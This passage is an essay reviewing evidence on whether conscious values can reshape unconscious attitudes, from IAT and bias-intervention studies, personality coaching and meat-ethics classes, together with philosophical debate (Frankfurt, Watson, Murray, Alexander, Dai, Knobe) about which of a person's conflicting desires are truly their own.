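If the IAT measures attitudes poorly, these failures are weak evidence about whether attitudes can change. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack compared scores on several kinds of tests taken by the same people and estimated, in Replication Index's *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020), that at most 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial attitudes. Most or all of that 20% also shows up in questionnaires, so on his analysis the test gives no evidence of a separate, hidden attitude.

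His critics dispute the analysis. Vianello and Bar-Anan, in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?*, show that other reasonable choices about which measures to include and how to relate them lead to different conclusions from the same data. Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021), in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?*, defend indirect tests, arguing that they measure how people respond without intention or control, as people often do in ordinary life. But even researchers who work with such tests have become less hopeful about them. The editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* concludes that the tests predict behavior weakly and add almost nothing to what questionnaires predict.

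Random error in the test cannot explain why the interventions stopped working, because errors in individual scores mostly average out across the several hundred students in each group. A more serious possibility is that the test largely measures something else, such as skill at switching between tasks, and that the interventions briefly affected that.

An unconscious value, as defined here, is also a *stable* tendency. These IAT scores correlate at .25 with the same people's scores a few days earlier, so they are at best weak evidence of one. The man who is uneasy around Black strangers may have a lasting tendency that the IAT hardly detects, so these experiments don't show whether he could get rid of it.

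### From scores to behavior

Many researchers tried to change automatic reactions because they expected behavior to change too. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested this expectation in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, which combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most of the studies were about relations between social groups, but others were about problems such as addiction. The best procedures for weakening an automatic bias reduced it by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and signs of publication bias suggest that the true effects are smaller. Only 6.6% of the samples were followed up later.

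With one exception, the procedures had trivial effects on behavior. Directly weakening an association, for example by pairing Black faces with pleasant words, changed behavior by about 0.10 standard deviations. In the 63 studies with enough data, Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that changes in automatic bias accounted for changes in behavior.

Such a link would be hard to detect even if it existed. In these studies, automatic measures correlated with behavior at .09. If that correlation reflects a causal influence, a procedure that reduced automatic bias by 0.25 standard deviations would change behavior by about 0.02 standard deviations (0.25 × 0.09). An experiment would need about 31,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The failure to find a link is therefore good evidence that the influence on behavior is small, but not that it is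 zero. If the measures are as poor as Schimmack thinks, the underlying reactions could also affect behavior more than the .09 correlation indicates.

The exception was a set of six procedures that made people feel threatened. These changed behavior by 0.39 standard deviations but hardly changed automatic measures. People can evidently start to behave differently without any detectable change in the reactions the tests record.

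Automatic reactions may be easier to shape when they are new. Forscher and colleagues left out studies of newly formed attitudes, but they describe one in which Smith, Ratliff and Nosek told people about unfamiliar policies, which they randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. Participants' automatic and stated attitudes toward the policies agreed fairly well, and still did five days later. Someone forming a first impression of a policy has no earlier reaction to overcome, unlike the man in the first example, who has had a lifetime to form his.

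The content of a message also seems to matter. In *Hooked on a feeling*, anti-smoking messages that appealed to emotion changed automatic evaluations of smoking more than factual ones did. This fits the earlier suggestion that people's reactions respond better to a vivid scene than to an argument. *Hooked on a feeling* also raises the possibility that some seemingly mechanical training works through conscious thought. Someone who repeatedly pushes away pictures of cigarettes may explain her behavior to herself ("I push them away because they are bad") and then be persuaded by the explanation. Her self-description would then help change her reaction, as in the feedback argument, but nobody has yet shown that the training works this way.

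### Reported values

Around 1970, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values directly by showing them a conflict among the values they held. Students ranked a list of values that included freedom and equality. Rokeach then showed them that students like themselves tended to rank freedom far above equality, and suggested that such people care a great deal about their own freedom and less about other people's. The students could compare this with their own rankings. The information about their answers was true, unlike the false feedback in choice blindness experiments, and if it changed their values, it did so by making them dissatisfied with themselves.

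More than a year later, students who had gone through this self-confrontation ranked equality higher than a control group did. They were also more likely to respond to a recruitment letter from the NAACP, the American civil rights organization. Politeness to the experimenter is a poor explanation, because the letter arrived months after the session and had no visible link to it. But answering a letter is deliberate, so a student who had decided that equality should matter more to her could reply without feeling any differently about the people she was helping.

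Few later experiments have followed people for so long. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments based on Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten types, such as power, tradition and benevolence. Most participants were students, and most experiments tried to strengthen concern for others. The review concludes that people's ratings or rankings of their values can change, but only two experiments tested participants weeks or months later, one after four weeks and one after three months.

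A rating taken soon after the task may not show a lasting change. Russo and colleagues explain that a cue can bring a value to mind and make it seem more important for a while, even to someone who doesn't usually care about it. For example, a man who has just watched a film about a flood may rate helping others above success, then reverse the order by the weekend. In their account, the change would last only if he built a new way of organizing his experience. This is more likely if the events that prompt it occur gradually and repeatedly, though they say the mechanism remains unclear. Most people are also satisfied with their values, so volunteers in these experiments may have had little reason to keep up a change that someone else had started.

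Whether a change appears to last can depend on which question researchers ask. In the randomized trial *Effect of a Short, Animated Storytelling Video on Transphobia Among US Parents*, parents who watched the video scored lower on a transphobia scale immediately, but not 30 days later. Their ratings of warmth toward transgender children stayed higher throughout, though the trial did not clearly show that these ratings changed differently from the control group's. Another video experiment, *A video intervention reduces racial bias in a representative sample*, retested 97 people after two weeks with a survey and an economic game. It found no significant return of bias in either, but with so few people it could easily have missed a partial return.

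### Trying to become more outgoing

People who want to change their personality come closer to changing themselves on purpose. Extraversion is a trait, not a value, but someone who wants to be more outgoing often wants to enjoy company more, not just go to more parties.

In 2015, Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley published two sixteen-week experiments with students who had said which traits they wanted to change. Students who wanted to increase a trait, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, tended to rate themselves slightly higher on it over time. Help with making specific plans increased the change in the second experiment, but the looser goal-setting exercise in the first had not helped. These results all came from self-reports, and someone who has spent four months hoping to become more outgoing has an obvious motive to think she has succeeded.

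Mirjam Stieger and her colleagues (2021) gave 1,523 adults a three-month smartphone coaching program to change a personality trait, with a control group that waited a month before starting. People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of about 0.5 standard deviations, and their friends, relatives and partners noticed an increase of about 0.35. People who wanted less of a trait reported a decrease of more than half a standard deviation, but these observers saw no reliable difference. The changes were still present three months after the program ended.

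Observers' reports make it less likely that participants only changed how they describe themselves. But observers see behavior and can only guess at feelings. A shy man who has learned to start conversations may seem more outgoing to his sister while he still counts the minutes until he can leave. She may also know about the program and be looking for improvement.

A recent German study, *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025), also measured automatic self-descriptions. It followed 165 people aged 19 to 78 through an eight-week course. They met in small groups for two hours a week, first to practice handling stress and then social skills, and did daily exercises between meetings. The researchers used questionnaires to measure how participants saw themselves, and an IAT to measure how readily they associated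 themselves with being calm or outgoing. They tested participants before, during and after the course, and again a year later.

Participants came to describe themselves as more emotionally stable and more extraverted, but their automatic self-associations changed only for extraversion. Those whose weekly reports of emotional stability improved most also changed their general self-descriptions most, without a matching change in their automatic associations. This is some of the best available evidence that deliberate practice can change results on an automatic measure, and that it sometimes does not.

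The evidence is still weaker than it looks. The study had a waiting-list control group, but only until the end of the course, and Küchler and colleagues did not use it in this analysis. Taking an IAT more than once can by itself change the score, as it did for the students in Lai's control group. An automatic association between "me" and "outgoing" is also closer to a quick version of the self-model than to a liking for company. A woman might immediately think of herself as outgoing when asked and still find parties exhausting.

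In *Effects of group counseling on height dissatisfaction and attentional bias in adolescence*, teenagers unhappy about their height felt better about their bodies after six group sessions, but their automatic attentional bias barely changed. The researchers recommend at least twelve sessions in future but have not tested whether that would be enough.

### A class on eating meat

A purchase is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, especially when the buyer doesn't know anyone is studying it. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a short video and discussed the topic for fifty minutes. The researchers then examined anonymized records of what students bought with their campus meal cards. Schwitzgebel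 told Scientific American that they chose meat as a topic partly because students' attitudes toward it vary and are unstable. Findings about meat may therefore not extend to convictions that people hold more firmly.

In an early summary, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) reported that 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. They also reported that the share of purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, the two months of records showed no sign of a return to earlier habits.

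An average drop of seven points could come from many students buying slightly less meat or from a few giving it up. The class apparently persuaded about 14% of its students, the difference between 43% and 29%. If all of those students had previously bought as much meat as everyone else and then stopped, the average would have fallen by 0.14 × 52, or about seven points. Most of the class could therefore have gone on eating as before, although this calculation doesn't show that they did.

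In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, and showed half of them a video with footage of factory farms. According to Faunalytics' summary, students had a worse opinion of factory farming afterward, pledged to eat less meat, and bought less of it in the dining halls. Because all the students read the argument, the study can isolate the effect of the video better than that of the argument.

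The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* describes another randomized trial, in which some classes heard a fifty-minute lecture on how food affects the climate and health. Researchers measured the effect using records of 49,301 meal purchases. The lecture reduced meat purchases, and in 2023 Andrew Jalil and colleagues reported that the reduction had lasted three years. The lecture also appealed to health, so the trial can't show that a moral value caused the change, but it is unusually strong evidence that a single session can change what people do for a long time.

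These are the best demonstrations that conscious reasons can change behavior outside a laboratory, but they don't show whether the students' appetites changed. One student may buy the lentils because she no longer wants a burger. Another may want a burger just as much as before but buy the lentils because of what she now believes. The meal card records the same purchase for both, although only the first student's unconscious value has changed.

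### Disgust at meat

The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues came closer to measuring appetite. They studied moralization, in which a matter of taste becomes a matter of right and wrong, as smoking did for many Americans. In 1997, they compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with those who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians reported more disgust at meat.

The comparison is useful because both groups had given up meat. People who haven't eaten meat for ten years might find it unpleasant just because it is unfamiliar, but this should affect both groups about equally, unless one gave it up earlier or more strictly. Something connected with the moral reason probably explains the rest of the difference.

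The disgust might still have come first. A woman who has always recoiled from blood and gristle may find arguments for vegetarianism unusually convincing, and later give them as her reason for not eating meat. In 2003, Daniel Fessler and colleagues surveyed people's general sensitivity to disgust and concluded that moral vegetarians' disgust at meat results from their moral beliefs rather than causing them. But a single survey can't establish which came first in anyone's life, and someone might be easily disgusted by meat without being easily disgusted in general.

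If Fessler is right, this is a clear example of a conscious value producing an unconscious one. A person decides for a reason that something is wrong, and later it disgusts her before she thinks of the reason. His account would also suggest why the race interventions did so little. The students in Lai's experiments spent a few minutes on a story, while a new vegetarian repeats her decision at every meal, thinks about where meat comes from, and may read about slaughterhouses or make vegetarian friends.

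### Practice, surroundings and other people

Comparisons like this one don't show that lasting change requires repeated action, because most of the programs compared also differ in other ways. In the German course, participants practiced new behavior, reflected on it, met the same people every week and chose a "training buddy". Any of these could have helped. Research on if-then plans has a similar problem. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a review, found that the studies with the longest follow-ups had usually repeated the intervention, so it is unclear how long the effect of a single session would have lasted.

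In a later study, Hudson and his colleagues (2019) gave people weekly challenges, such as introducing themselves to a stranger. Those who completed more challenges changed more on the traits they had chosen, and accepting challenges without completing them was not enough. This supports the idea that behavior matters, but participants decided for themselves how many challenges to complete, and someone who was already becoming more outgoing would have found it easier to talk to strangers.

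The meat class is a partial counterexample, since students' purchases changed for months after a single session. But students eat several times a day, so those the class persuaded had many chances to practice. People who decide to be fairer to Black strangers may get much less practice, particularly if they live and work mostly among white people.

A person's surroundings could support a change even without further effort. Lai and colleagues cite studies in which automatic attitudes or stereotypes changed in students who had a roommate of a different race or a female professor. In most such studies, the experience was still going on when researchers measured the attitudes, so they might have changed back later. An exception was a six-month school program that taught eleven- and twelve-year-olds about the music and culture of Cape Verde. The children showed less preference for light skin,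 both automatic and stated, up to two years after the program ended. Children's attitudes may be easier to change than adults', and the program combined new information with months of enjoyable activity.

*Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* reports that automatic attitudes about race and sexual orientation became more egalitarian across society over thirteen years, while changes produced in the laboratory vanish within hours or days. Perhaps a person's daily surroundings keep teaching her the same associations, so a brief lesson has little lasting effect unless the surroundings change too. But people's conscious values also changed in those years. They may have changed the unconscious ones, or both may have changed because of new laws, television programs and openly gay colleagues.

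Other people can provide both practice and approval. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* used a repeated game in which participants decided how far to trust partners from another ethnic group. Their bias decreased as they saw how these partners actually played. The researchers did not test whether the change lasted, but they note that the effects of contact between groups seem to last a month or more, compared with a few days for interventions aimed at implicit bias. Such experience may change trust without the help of a conscious value. A man who joins an ethnically mixed football team because he likes football could lose his unease as quickly as one who joins to overcome it.

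To separate these influences, researchers could recruit volunteers who want the same change and independently randomize who practices, who moves to a new group or routine, and who has a partner to encourage them. Covering every combination would take eight groups. If practice worked equally well for people with no partner and no new group or routine, researchers could reasonably credit the practice. No study described here has done this.

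### Evidence still to come

Randomized studies of meat classes could answer the main question with few changes. Researchers would need to measure disgust, or how much students enjoyed a meal with meat, before the class and again several months later. If students persuaded by the argument ended up wanting meat less than others who had eaten equally little of it for another reason, such as a cheaper vegetarian menu, we should be considerably more confident that conscious values can change unconscious ones directly. If both groups lost their appetite for meat equally, the change would be due to eating less of it, and the moral belief would have mattered only because it led students to do so.

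We should be less confident that people can change their unconscious values on purpose if students persuaded to avoid meat were still avoiding it after a year but wanted it as much as ever. The same would be true if a reliable measure of unease showed no difference between people who had spent months trying to overcome it and people who had never tried. Small changes on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) are weak evidence either way, because the same person often scores differently when retested and participants can shift their scores by following an instruction.

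Failure in one area would also not rule out success in another. The man who is uneasy around strangers of another race wants to lose a reaction that he probably didn't choose and that his surroundings may still reinforce. A new vegetarian is trying to acquire a reaction, and practices at every meal. Most of the careful experiments on automatic reactions have been about losing them, while the most hopeful evidence, from Rozin's vegetarians, is about acquiring them.

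## When the two conflict, which values are really one's own?

The man who is uneasy around strangers of another race would probably say that the unease isn't really his, because he never chose it and wishes it would go away. A critic might answer that the unease shows his real attitude, and that he talks about equality because people expect it. Both assume that only one of the two attitudes is really his own. If one of them is right, that might also settle which attitude he should endorse, since most people think they have more reason to follow a value that is truly theirs.

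### Two theories about a drinker

People have the same argument about akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), the essayist Scott Alexander compares two theories of it. Suppose a man who has lost his wife and children through drinking says he wants to stop. According to the Naive Theory, he truly wants to stop, but his urges override that wish. According to the Cynic's Theory, he truly wants to drink and says otherwise to win approval.

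Alexander takes the Cynic's Theory from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks much talk about self-control is social desirability bias, the habit of saying what other people want to hear. A drunk gets some pity if he says he was a fool, but he would horrify people if he said he liked whiskey better than his family. He can keep drinking either way, so he has a reason to say he was a fool.

Alexander thinks this is usually false if it means that the drinker is knowingly lying. Dieters don't take out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or if they do, they feel guilty. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. He admits that readers have only his word for this, unless they have had the same experience or caught someone struggling in private.

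The cynic can reply that the drinker has fooled himself too, since people are more convincing when they believe what they say. But Alexander argues that the two theories then describe the same facts. On both, the man consciously and sincerely wants to stop, and unconscious processes lead him to drink. The theories differ only on which preference deserves to be called real and to get our sympathy. Defenders of the Naive Theory choose the conscious one and look for ways to control the drinking. Cynics choose the unconscious one and think he should stop claiming that he wants to quit.

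That may go slightly too far, because the two sides could still make different predictions. Suppose the man moved to a town where everyone admired heavy drinkers. A cynic who thinks his wish to stop drinking comes from other people's disapproval should expect it to fade, while someone who thinks it comes from missing his children should expect it to last. But even if the wish faded, it could have been his own while he had it, just as a person's taste in clothes is her own even though she would dress differently in another country.

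Which values we label a person's own can matter in politics. Alexander imagines a wealthy woman who belongs to several environmental organizations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling car. If she votes for the tax, she is voting for what she wants according to the Naive Theory, but against what she wants according to the Cynic's.

### Revealed preference

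Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, and call the result revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost the same, they conclude that she prefers apples. This is reasonable for predicting sales, which depend only on what people buy. But Alexander points out that the word "revealed" favors the cynic, since it suggests that buying something exposes a truth that the buyer's beliefs had hidden.

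Choices can also conflict. The drinker might open a bottle at night and pour the rest down the sink in the morning. If each choice reveals a preference, he has two conflicting preferences, and an observer needs a further reason to call one of them his real preference.

Caplan sees a possible sign that people never really wanted to change in their lack of interest in StickK, a service that lets users commit to losing money if they break a resolution. But Alexander sees no reason to expect the conscious side to have more power over signing up than over anything else. Someone who keeps putting off work may also put off registering with StickK.

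Readers of Alexander's essay discussed another of Caplan's arguments, about obsessive-compulsive disorder. Caplan thinks people who wash their hands over and over do so because they prefer to, since they would stop if someone held a gun to their heads. One reader answered that a man with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint. Another tried to defend the argument by suggesting that people with the disorder want to be unusually certain that their hands are clean or the door is locked. But others said that someone may need to lock a door exactly nine times and be distressed to have locked it eleven. A reader with the disorder described touching a red dish on the way out for fear that her mother would otherwise die, while knowing perfectly well that the dish made no difference.

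Caplan could say that these people prefer particular numbers or dishes. But another reader remarked that, by that standard, a willow prefers to lean with the wind. If every action counts as evidence of a matching preference, saying that the drinker prefers drinking adds nothing to the fact that he drinks.

Choices are still evidence of a person's values, particularly when they are varied and private and require sacrifice. If the man turned down treatment for twenty years, avoided his sober friends and moved to be nearer a bar, it would be hard to believe that he mainly wanted to stop drinking.

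### Wanting to want

Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it is potentially rational, is informed by morality, and is where experience is felt. The last reason is a weak argument against the whiskey, since the drinker consciously feels the craving and enjoys the drink. Philosophers have offered more precise reasons to identify a person with his conscious side.

The best-known answer comes from Harry Frankfurt, whose account Dylan Murray (2017) summarizes in *Hijacking Reason*. In 1971, Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. He imagined two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The willing addict wants his craving to move him to act, while the unwilling addict wants it not to. The unwilling addict is alienated from the craving, even though it occurs in his own mind and he acts on it. Both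 differ from a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. By this standard, if a drinker wants his wish to stop drinking to be the one that moves him, that wish is his own, and his craving is not.

But a second-order desire is just another desire, and it is unclear why it should represent the whole person. If it does so because the person approves of it, that approval seems to require a third-order desire, then a fourth, and so on. If it needs no approval, perhaps the first-order desire didn't need any either. A woman whose parents mocked ambition, for example, may want not to be ambitious, and perhaps she should suspect that this second-order wish, rather than her ambition, is not her own.

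Frankfurt later answered that the series of approvals can end when a person is wholehearted, meaning that she has no inclination to change the desire in question. Someone who has thoroughly settled a matter doesn't need to keep approving of her own approval. But a person can be settled because she was brought up never to question her desires. The answer also gives little help to the drinker, because he changes his mind most evenings and so hasn't settled the matter.

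In 1975, Gary Watson proposed that the important difference is between desiring something and valuing it, which involves judging it good or worth doing. A driver stuck behind a learner may want to ram the learner's car but see nothing good about doing so. On Watson's view, people's own values are found in their judgments of what is worthwhile, so the drinker's own values lie in his judgment that life with his children is better than life with whiskey. He reaches that judgment by thinking about his children and the whiskey rather than by ranking his desires, so the view seems to avoid the regress.

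However, his judgments may themselves depend on his unconscious attitudes. Murray describes research in which people compared white and Black college applicants. When the white applicant had better grades and the Black applicant had better test scores, most people ranked grades as more important for admission, but when the researchers reversed the qualifications, most ranked test scores as more important. They had apparently adjusted their standards to fit a preference they would have rejected. Murray calls this hijacking, because the attitude works through a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Similarly, if the drinker concludes that whiskey keeps him sociable and that sociable men make better fathers, his judgment may agree with his craving because the craving shaped it.

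A person can also judge one thing to be better but be more deeply attached to another. A surgeon may believe that surgery is far more worthwhile than carpentry, yet feel like himself only in his workshop. Watson could say that the surgeon must also judge carpentry to be good for him in some way, but the surgeon may think so only because he discovered how much he loved carpentry.

Michael Bratman gives more weight to what people do with their judgments. Christine Korsgaard suggested that people's identities include the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "mother" or "scientist". Bratman objects that thinking of oneself in some way doesn't make one that way. In his account, a person identifies with a desire when she has a settled policy of treating it as a reason when deciding how to act. The drinker's love for his children would count as his own if he regularly gave it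 weight in planning his weekends, even if he sometimes failed to carry out the plan. It would not count if he thought of himself as a devoted father but never let this affect his plans.

### The button test

A simpler test is whether the person would press a button that removed the desire. A dieter who sees a cookie may feel a strong urge to eat it, but he would press a button that removed the urge. With no cookie in sight, he wouldn't want to press a button that put one in his stomach. A boy who wants to become an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but he would refuse a button that removed his ambition, because then he would never get to space. If someone distracted him until he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry, whereas the dieter would hardly mind having forgotten the cookie.

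The test separates urges from goals quite well. An urge depends on a cue, so once the cue is gone, the dieter has no reason to protect the urge. The boy does have a reason to protect his ambition, because he would be less likely to achieve it if he stopped wanting it. By this test, the drinker's craving is just an urge if he would happily lose it, and his wish to be with his children is something more.

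Asking whether someone would press a button to remove a desire is less useful for deciding which desires are their own. A woman in love with someone who will never love her back might press the button to end her misery, but it would be odd to conclude that the love had never been hers. The answer can also depend on timing. A man with a job interview tomorrow might want to lose his taste for reading about television shows, then want it back after the interview.

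The test does not always favor conscious values. Suppose a man calls himself rootless and has never said that his home village matters to him. Yet he takes the slower train because it passes the village, reads about its floods, and keeps finding reasons not to sell his mother's house. If someone pointed this out and offered him the button, he might be surprised to find how little he wanted to press it. The teacher might also refuse to lose her taste for influence once she saw what it did for her pupils. By contrast, a son who sincerely believes that he should care about the family firm might be relieved to stop caring about it.

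The man's attachment to his village had been guiding him for years before he refused the button, though supporters of the test could rightly reply that it becomes conscious as soon as he refuses. The test may therefore show which unconscious values he would endorse if he knew about them. But it can't show that his conscious side is the real one, because he uses that side to answer the question, and a cynic would expect the answer to be self-serving.

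### The public relations officer

A common defense of the unconscious side compares the conscious mind to a public relations officer who presents a person's motives in the best light and sincerely believes the presentation. Alexander develops this idea into a speculative model in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010). In this model, people mainly pursue sex, status and survival, but win friends by valuing compassion and honor. Most people are poor liars, so it helps if the part of the mind that controls speech sincerely believes in compassion and honor.

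Words alone wouldn't be enough, because friends would notice someone whose conduct never matched them. In the model, a person therefore acts on an admirable value when the benefit to her reputation exceeds the cost. A simple way to write this is

*bp* > *c*,

where *b* is what it would be worth to have others believe that she holds the value, *p* is how much the act raises the probability that they believe it, and *c* is the cost of the act. Alexander's example is a man who hopes to impress a woman by donating to save the rainforest. Say, with invented numbers, that it would be worth $500 to him for her to believe that he cares, and that a donation of any size makes this 20 percentage points more likely. A $50 donation is worthwhile, since 0.2 × 500 = 100, but a $1,000 donation is not.

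He also has to keep convincing himself, so he may give a little even when nobody is watching. Alexander recalls crossing the street to avoid a beggar, perhaps because refusing would have made it harder to think of himself as compassionate. Someone who wanted to give, or who was content to refuse, would have had little reason to cross.

The model fits many familiar cases of hypocrisy, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. One reader objected that consciousness does more than public relations, since it also helps people concentrate on a book and ignore background noise. Others pointed out that some people are openly selfish, and that anyone reasonably good at introspection finds conflicting goals, not just admirable ones. Alexander himself says the model doesn't explain why people sometimes criticize their own reactions in public, as when a nervous passenger says she knows flying is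 safe.

People's ideals may still be real even if the model is right about why people have them. Hunger probably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but a hungry man wants food. Similarly, compassion may have evolved because it attracted allies, but a woman who sits up with a dying neighbor wants her neighbor to be comfortable. The comparison with a press officer is also partly misleading, because a press officer who believes the company's slogans usually has no power over its policies, whereas a drinker who believes he should stop sometimes stops.

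### Can someone care about a thing unconsciously?

Murray's case for the unconscious side is that some unconscious attitudes are themselves ways of caring, which doesn't require treating conscious values as advertising. Philosophers who disagree often say that automatic attitudes respond poorly to reasons and needn't be consistent with the rest of what a person thinks, so they can't express who she is. Murray accepts this for most automatic attitudes but makes an exception for implicit self-associations, which link a person's concept of herself with other things, such as her family, her neighborhood or a prejudice.

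Murray builds on Frankfurt's later work, in which caring about something means being invested in it, so that one feels its successes as gains and its failures as losses. He thinks that self-associations can produce the same kind of investment without any conscious judgment. Some of his evidence comes from the experiments in which people like an item better after choosing it. Gawronski, Bodenhausen and Becker found this effect for paintings in people with positive automatic associations with themselves, but not in people with negative ones. Their explanation is that choosing a painting connects it with the self, and some of the feeling attached to the self then carries over to it.

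These attitudes also have to fit together to some extent. Someone deeply attached to both sides of a family feud would both gain and lose from every quarrel. Murray argues that this need to fit together gives self-associations a rough unity, so they can amount to a point of view even if the person never reasoned her way to it.

Murray then imagines a police officer who sincerely believes in racial equality and has taken training to reduce his bias, but shoots someone because of an automatic racial prejudice. In one version, the prejudice is tied to the officer's self-worth, and the shooting gives him a feeling of pride and racial superiority. In the other, the prejudice has nothing to do with how he feels about himself. Murray thinks the officer is more to blame in the first version, because the act expresses something he cares about. Anyone who agrees, as many people probably will, accepts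 that sincerely rejecting an attitude isn't enough to stop it from being one's own.

The psychological evidence is weaker than the example. Much of it uses the Implicit Association Test, whose scores are unstable and whose meaning is disputed. In one experiment that Murray cites, people pressed the same key for words about themselves and for one type of clock, digital or analog, and then showed an automatic preference for that type. A preference created this way is very different from caring about clocks. To support Murray's conclusion, self-associations would have to be stable and affect what people feel and do over time.

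Being invested in something also differs from valuing it. A student's opinion of herself may rise and fall with her weight, even though she thinks this is stupid and longs to be free of it. Murray could say that she cares about her weight and wishes she didn't. That seems fair, but it means that a concern can be hers without her having any reason to endorse it. The officer's prejudice is a concern of this kind. Murray concludes that people are partly their conscious values and partly their implicit self-associations.

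### The master-slave model

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes an imaginary agent made of two smaller agents, a master that stands for the unconscious parts of the mind and a slave that stands for the conscious parts. Dai built the model to test proposals for extracting a well-defined set of preferences from humans.

The master's ultimate aims are health, sex, status and power. Only the slave can move the body, but the master can reward the slave with pleasure, punish it with pain, and change what it ultimately values. The slave seeks pleasure, avoids pain and pursues whatever other values the master has given it. It doesn't know that the master exists, so its pleasures simply seem to follow certain events, and its interests seem to change for no reason.

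Suppose the master calculates that this agent could gain status as a mathematician, so it gives the slave a passion for number theory. The slave studies for years and truthfully says that it loves mathematics for its own sake. Later, the master finds that politics offers more status and power, so it replaces the passion. The slave suddenly becomes convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy.

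The model reproduces several puzzling features of human beings. People can sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons, then lose interest in altruism once their power is secure. They say they want pleasure, but many would refuse to have an electrode stimulate their pleasure centers all day. Under the model, the master has given the slave an aversion to this because someone lying there would gain little status or power. The model may also explain why people's interests are so varied, though one reader doubted that it accounts for interest in mathematics, arguing that too few mathematicians gain much status to explain all the talent that goes into the field.

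Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences count.

1. **Both parties as one agent.** The master's aims are then the agent's real ones, and the slave's love of number theory is only a means to them. A chess program may have a routine for protecting its queen, but nobody thinks protecting the queen is what the program is ultimately for. Dai asks why anyone should treat the slave differently from a routine like that.
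2. **The slave alone.** One reason to treat it differently is that the slave is conscious and the master isn't, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave also runs things from day to day, and could do something irreversible before the master had a chance to change its mind. But the slave's preferences are unstable. Someone who asked in March might hear that number theory matters most, and someone who asked in June might hear that it is a waste of time. Dai thinks it would be wrong for the answer to depend on the date.
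3. **A compromise between them.** Dai associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, but says he doesn't really understand the reasons for it. Whether anyone can bargain with an unconscious mind is a further difficulty.

One reader replied to Dai's worry about instability that people often love things they found by chance. A woman who met her husband because she missed a train doesn't usually love him less for it, even on reflection. This is a good answer to the worry that the slave's values have arbitrary causes, but a weaker one to the worry that they keep changing, because she would have reason to be troubled if she expected to love someone else soon.

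The model also complicates revealed preference. In Alexander's account of the drinker, unconscious processes determine what he does. In Dai's model, the slave does everything, though Dai acknowledges that he has left out akrasia. Judging by the mathematician's actions, an observer who followed him for a month would conclude that he loves number theory, while one who followed him for thirty years might conclude that he loves status.

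The model seems to require a fact about which party is the person, but people who use it can't always tell. One reader said that his master "realized" computer games brought him no status in the real world, so it stopped him from enjoying them, and he gave them up. Another reader suspected that he had realized this himself. As with the two theories of the drinker, the two readers could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether he or his master had done it.

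### Looking for the true self

If the facts about a conflict don't settle which side is real, people must be deciding in some other way. The philosopher Joshua Knobe offered an explanation in an article about Mark Pierpont, a campaigner in the "ex-gay" movement who was himself attracted to men. According to The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe argued that people who think a gay life is worth living will tend to see Pierpont's attraction as his true self, and that people who don't will tend to disagree.

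In a series of experiments, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad, and that these judgments depended on their own moral values.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. Participants imagined a person very different from themselves who had changed, and said whether the new behavior reflected the person's true self or only a surface self. In the scenario about alcoholism, among those who picked one or the other, 67% (267 of 400) saw the true self in a change for the better, and 37% (139 of 377) saw it in a change for the worse.

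Across all the scenarios, participants saw the true self in an average of 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones, a clear but modest difference. The effect was smaller than in the original experiment, and the scenarios about a boss and a romantic partner didn't fit the pattern when participants had to choose between the two selves.

The influence of politics was much larger than in the original. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how far various changes reflected a person's true self. Some changes fitted liberal values, such as those concerning global warming or gender equality, and others fitted conservative ones, such as those concerning patriotism or belief in God. Lee and Feldman report these average ratings:

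| Participants | Changes toward liberal values | Changes toward conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

People may believe they are good deep down because it flatters them. But a contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* points out that people judge others in the same way, and they have little to gain by flattering an imaginary stranger. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects this tendency with similar moral influences on judgments about what a person values and whether she has shown weakness of will.

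When a liberal and a conservative disagree about whether the same change reflects someone's true self, at least one of them is reading something into the story, and their politics seem to influence the judgment. These experiments don't show that nobody has a true self, though. Most people might really be good underneath, and the participants might have noticed this.

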